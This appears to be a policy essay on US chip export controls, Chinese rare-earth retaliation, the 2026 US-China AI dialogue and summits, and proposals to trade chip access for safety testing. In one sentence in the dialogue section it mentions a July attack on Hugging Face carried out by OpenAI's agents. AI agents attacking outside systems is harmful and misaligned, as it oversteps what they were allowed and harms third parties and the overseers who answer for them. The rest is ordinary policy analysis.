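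The controls also help Chinese chip makers. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls forced China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient set of technologies. President Trump made a similar point after the November summit, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026): "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." If so, the leverage from chips declines every year, and a government that wants to trade that leverage for safety should do so early. Controls on chipmaking machines slow this decline.

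Chatham House adds that better algorithms make chips less useful as a point of control, and it criticises Washington for changing its policy so often. Its main concern is the effect on allies' planning, but the same inconsistency weakens any offer to China. Beijing has little reason to make concessions for access that the next administration, or the same one a few months later, might withdraw.

Both sides could be partly right, because leverage can be real now and still decline. They disagree mostly about how fast it is declining and whether the US government would ever use it to promote safety.

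### Rare earths and the truce

China has leverage of its own. It refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and motors, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced new controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, this time in response to Trump's tariffs. On 9 October, ten days after BIS published the affiliates rule, it announced much broader controls. These would have covered some foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, and would have required case-by-case review of exports for use in advanced chips and military AI.

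Trump and Xi agreed to a truce on 30 October 2025, and both governments suspended their autumn measures. They have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The ban of December 2024 is the best evidence that chip controls provoke retaliation, because it came a day after new chip controls, when no new tariffs were in force. The April measures provide little evidence about chip controls. The October measures are harder to interpret. The affiliates rule probably affected their timing, but Beijing could hardly have drafted such an elaborate system in the ten days after the rule, and the two governments were also fighting over tariffs and port fees. Chinese officials may have prepared the measures in advance as leverage for the summit.

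The truce shows that the United States can trade an export control for something it wants. It had done the same in the summer of 2025, when it lifted restrictions on chip-design software as part of a deal over rare earths. But a government can use each control only once in a bargain, and in both cases the United States gave up controls to get minerals that China had been selling freely a year earlier. Neither deal required anyone to test a model or admit an inspector.

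### The H200 chips that Beijing held back

In December 2025 the United States agreed to sell China a much better chip than Huawei could supply in quantity, and the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying it. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the clearest sign that China isn't racing to build AI that matches people at most tasks, because a country in that race would take the better chip. But a government that expects a long race might also refuse the chip, so that its own chip makers keep their customers.

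In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That is hard to reconcile with the about 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, unless Chinese companies wanted the chips but their government would not let them take delivery. An American offer therefore has to satisfy the Chinese government as well as the developer.

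It is unclear whether the controls caused Beijing's reluctance, which partly reflects its older goal of self-sufficiency. Washington asked for no AI safeguards in return for the H200, so the offer didn't test whether China would trade safety commitments for chips. Still, the episode suggests that offering an older chip, on terms Washington can change at will, is not enough to win much cooperation.

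Trump doesn't seem inclined to offer more. On 20 November he said he wanted China to get only "older chips". He also told Fox News that the United States might sell Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

### The dialogue announced in September

At the end of Xi's visit in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. China's Commerce Ministry said the dialogue was part of the existing trade talks, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who had already held a first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Having the same two men handle trade and AI makes it easier to link chips with safety, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could stop the safety talks.

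A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster then described what Chinese negotiators hoped to discuss, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*. Their first item was a common way to grade risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. The account argued that later coordination would be impossible without a shared definition of major risk. The negotiators also wanted rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and with what information. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

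These are sensible subjects, but the arrangements still lacked detail. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Two days before the November summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

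The dialogue began while strict chip controls were in force, so controls don't make such talks impossible. Showing that they helped is harder, because the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had given both governments a more obvious reason to want a warning channel.

In an earlier round of diplomacy, American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the time, China had almost no chance of a licence for a chip like the H200. By September 2026 it could buy some, yet the later talks produced similarly modest commitments. Two cases under different presidents are weak evidence, but they suggest that chip policy has had little effect on modest agreements about shared dangers.

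### A new rule just before a summit

BIS issued its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, as Trump set off for a summit in Shenzhen. The next day China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

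The summit went ahead, with Xi greeting Trump at the airport. They met for an hour on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention chips.

Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed not to let AI launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. At the summit he had said that the United States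 opposed "any form of globalist regulation". By early December neither government seemed to have announced that the AI dialogue session due in November had taken place.

The timing of this rule makes it a slightly better test than the other events. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that the rule was rather hasty and that domestic pressure and rivalry between departments had driven it. Chen's explanation is plausible, because Jensen Huang had just lost his job over the Nvidia and Megaspeed scandal. If Chen is right, Washington did not time the rule in response to how the AI talks were going, and the fact that the talks survived is some evidence that a new control need not end them.

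But nobody knows what Xi would have offered without the rule. He may have decided against discussing inspections or a firm reporting threshold because of it. Retaliation may also come later, since the truce expires on 10 January and the rule's grace period for existing data centres ends in February. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing still treated the rule as a problem the two governments could manage.

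Diplomacy can weaken controls, too. Head Topics cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. Asked before the summit how hard to press Beijing, he replied, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". Like the decision not to publish the DeepSeek listing, this suggests that Washington has often put its wider relationship with Beijing ahead of controls.

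### Chips in return for safeguards

A government can take a middle course and allow chips to be sold or rented only to buyers who accept conditions. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restriction alone pushes people towards smugglers and unmonitored providers. If they can use a monitored cloud service at a reasonable price, more of them stay where auditors can see them, although those who want to avoid oversight will still leave. The smuggling he cites shows that people evade controls, but nobody has yet compared restriction alone with conditional access.

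Under American rules, companies can already get access in exchange for information. A chip designer that BIS has approved can vouch for its own product to the factory. Other designers from Taiwan and friendly countries can do the same if they give the factory details about their customers, which the factory passes on to BIS. The reporting exemption for American-owned companies in the November 2026 rule works similarly.

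Both arrangements let honest companies avoid a slow licence process while BIS learns where the chips go. However, eligibility depends on a company's nationality, so a Chinese developer can't qualify by reporting more, and none of the information concerns model safety. To turn either arrangement into an incentive for safety, BIS would have to open it to Chinese companies and ask applicants about their models.

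Governments have shared nuclear technology on conditions since the 1950s, when the United States began helping other countries build civilian reactors in return for promises of peaceful use and, usually, inspections. Promises alone proved inadequate. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied on a pledge of peaceful use, without international inspections. In response, suppliers tightened their conditions.

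China itself accepted such a bargain, limiting its nuclear dealings with Iran while American technology was on offer. It signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 1985, but Congress barred exports until the president certified that China was not helping other countries get nuclear weapons. In 1997 China promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran. The agreement took effect in 1998, and the American company Westinghouse later won a contract for four reactors in China. China also had other reasons to limit its dealings with Iran, including its wider relations with Washington.

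### What would attract a Chinese developer?

The chips would have to be clearly better than Huawei's and available in large numbers, and access to them would have to last. Suppose access is worth $1 billion a year to a developer, which must first spend $2.5 billion on audits, security and adapting its software. If there is an even chance each year that the US government withdraws the offer, access lasts two years on average and is worth $2 billion, so the developer declines. If the chance is one in five, access lasts five years on average and is worth $5 billion, so the developer accepts. A multi-year licence that BIS could cancel only for listed violations might therefore attract more developers than a faster chip would.

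The Chinese government would also have to agree. It would probably refuse chips that the American government could switch off, or American inspectors with free access to a laboratory's methods. A Chinese or neutral auditor could instead confirm that a test took place and report the result without revealing how the model works. American laboratories would need to accept similar checks, since Xi wants relations based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

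Rented chips suit this kind of bargain better than sold ones, because a data centre can stop serving a customer that breaks its promises, while a buyer would keep its chips. BIS already reviews applications from data centres with many Chinese customers case by case. It could, for example, license a Malaysian data centre to rent a large cluster to Moonshot if Moonshot tested each model before publishing the weights and the data centre kept records of Moonshot's training runs. There might be less computing capacity to rent in future, though, because Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

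### Why strength is hard to trade for safety

The greatest difficulty is that the American controls are meant to keep China behind. A Chinese laboratory that passed every safety test would still become a stronger competitor if it got more chips. At the growth rates assumed earlier, doubling its computing power would bring it 3.3 months closer to the frontier.

In the earlier example with five developers, the total risk was 2.8 percent a year while one developer stayed outside the rules. If that developer agreed to become as careful as the others in exchange for chips, the total would fall to 1 percent, or to 1.2 percent if the extra computing power doubled its remaining risk. A government concerned only with accidents would accept the smaller lead, but one that also fears a stronger Chinese army or wants its own companies to win might refuse.

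Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, while his department and the National Security Council directed the rule on remote access, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He considers America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so in his view lifting a control in return for safety measures gives up one kind of protection to gain another. Beijing therefore has reason to doubt that any safety measure would get the controls lifted.

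Congress could make a trade harder still. If the final defence bill bans sales of the best chips for 18 months or longer, the president will have less to offer during that time. The ban would strengthen his position only if Congress also let him lift it when China met specific conditions.

The nuclear agreement with China avoided much of this difficulty. Its main condition concerned what China supplied to other countries, and civilian reactors added little to China's own nuclear arsenal. AI chips are harder to separate from military power, but both governments worry about third parties. Bessent has suggested discussing the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, and Beijing cited misuse by such actors when it proposed its own AI export rules. Renting computing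 power to China in return for testing open-weight models before release would address that worry, and Washington could start with an amount too small to threaten its lead.
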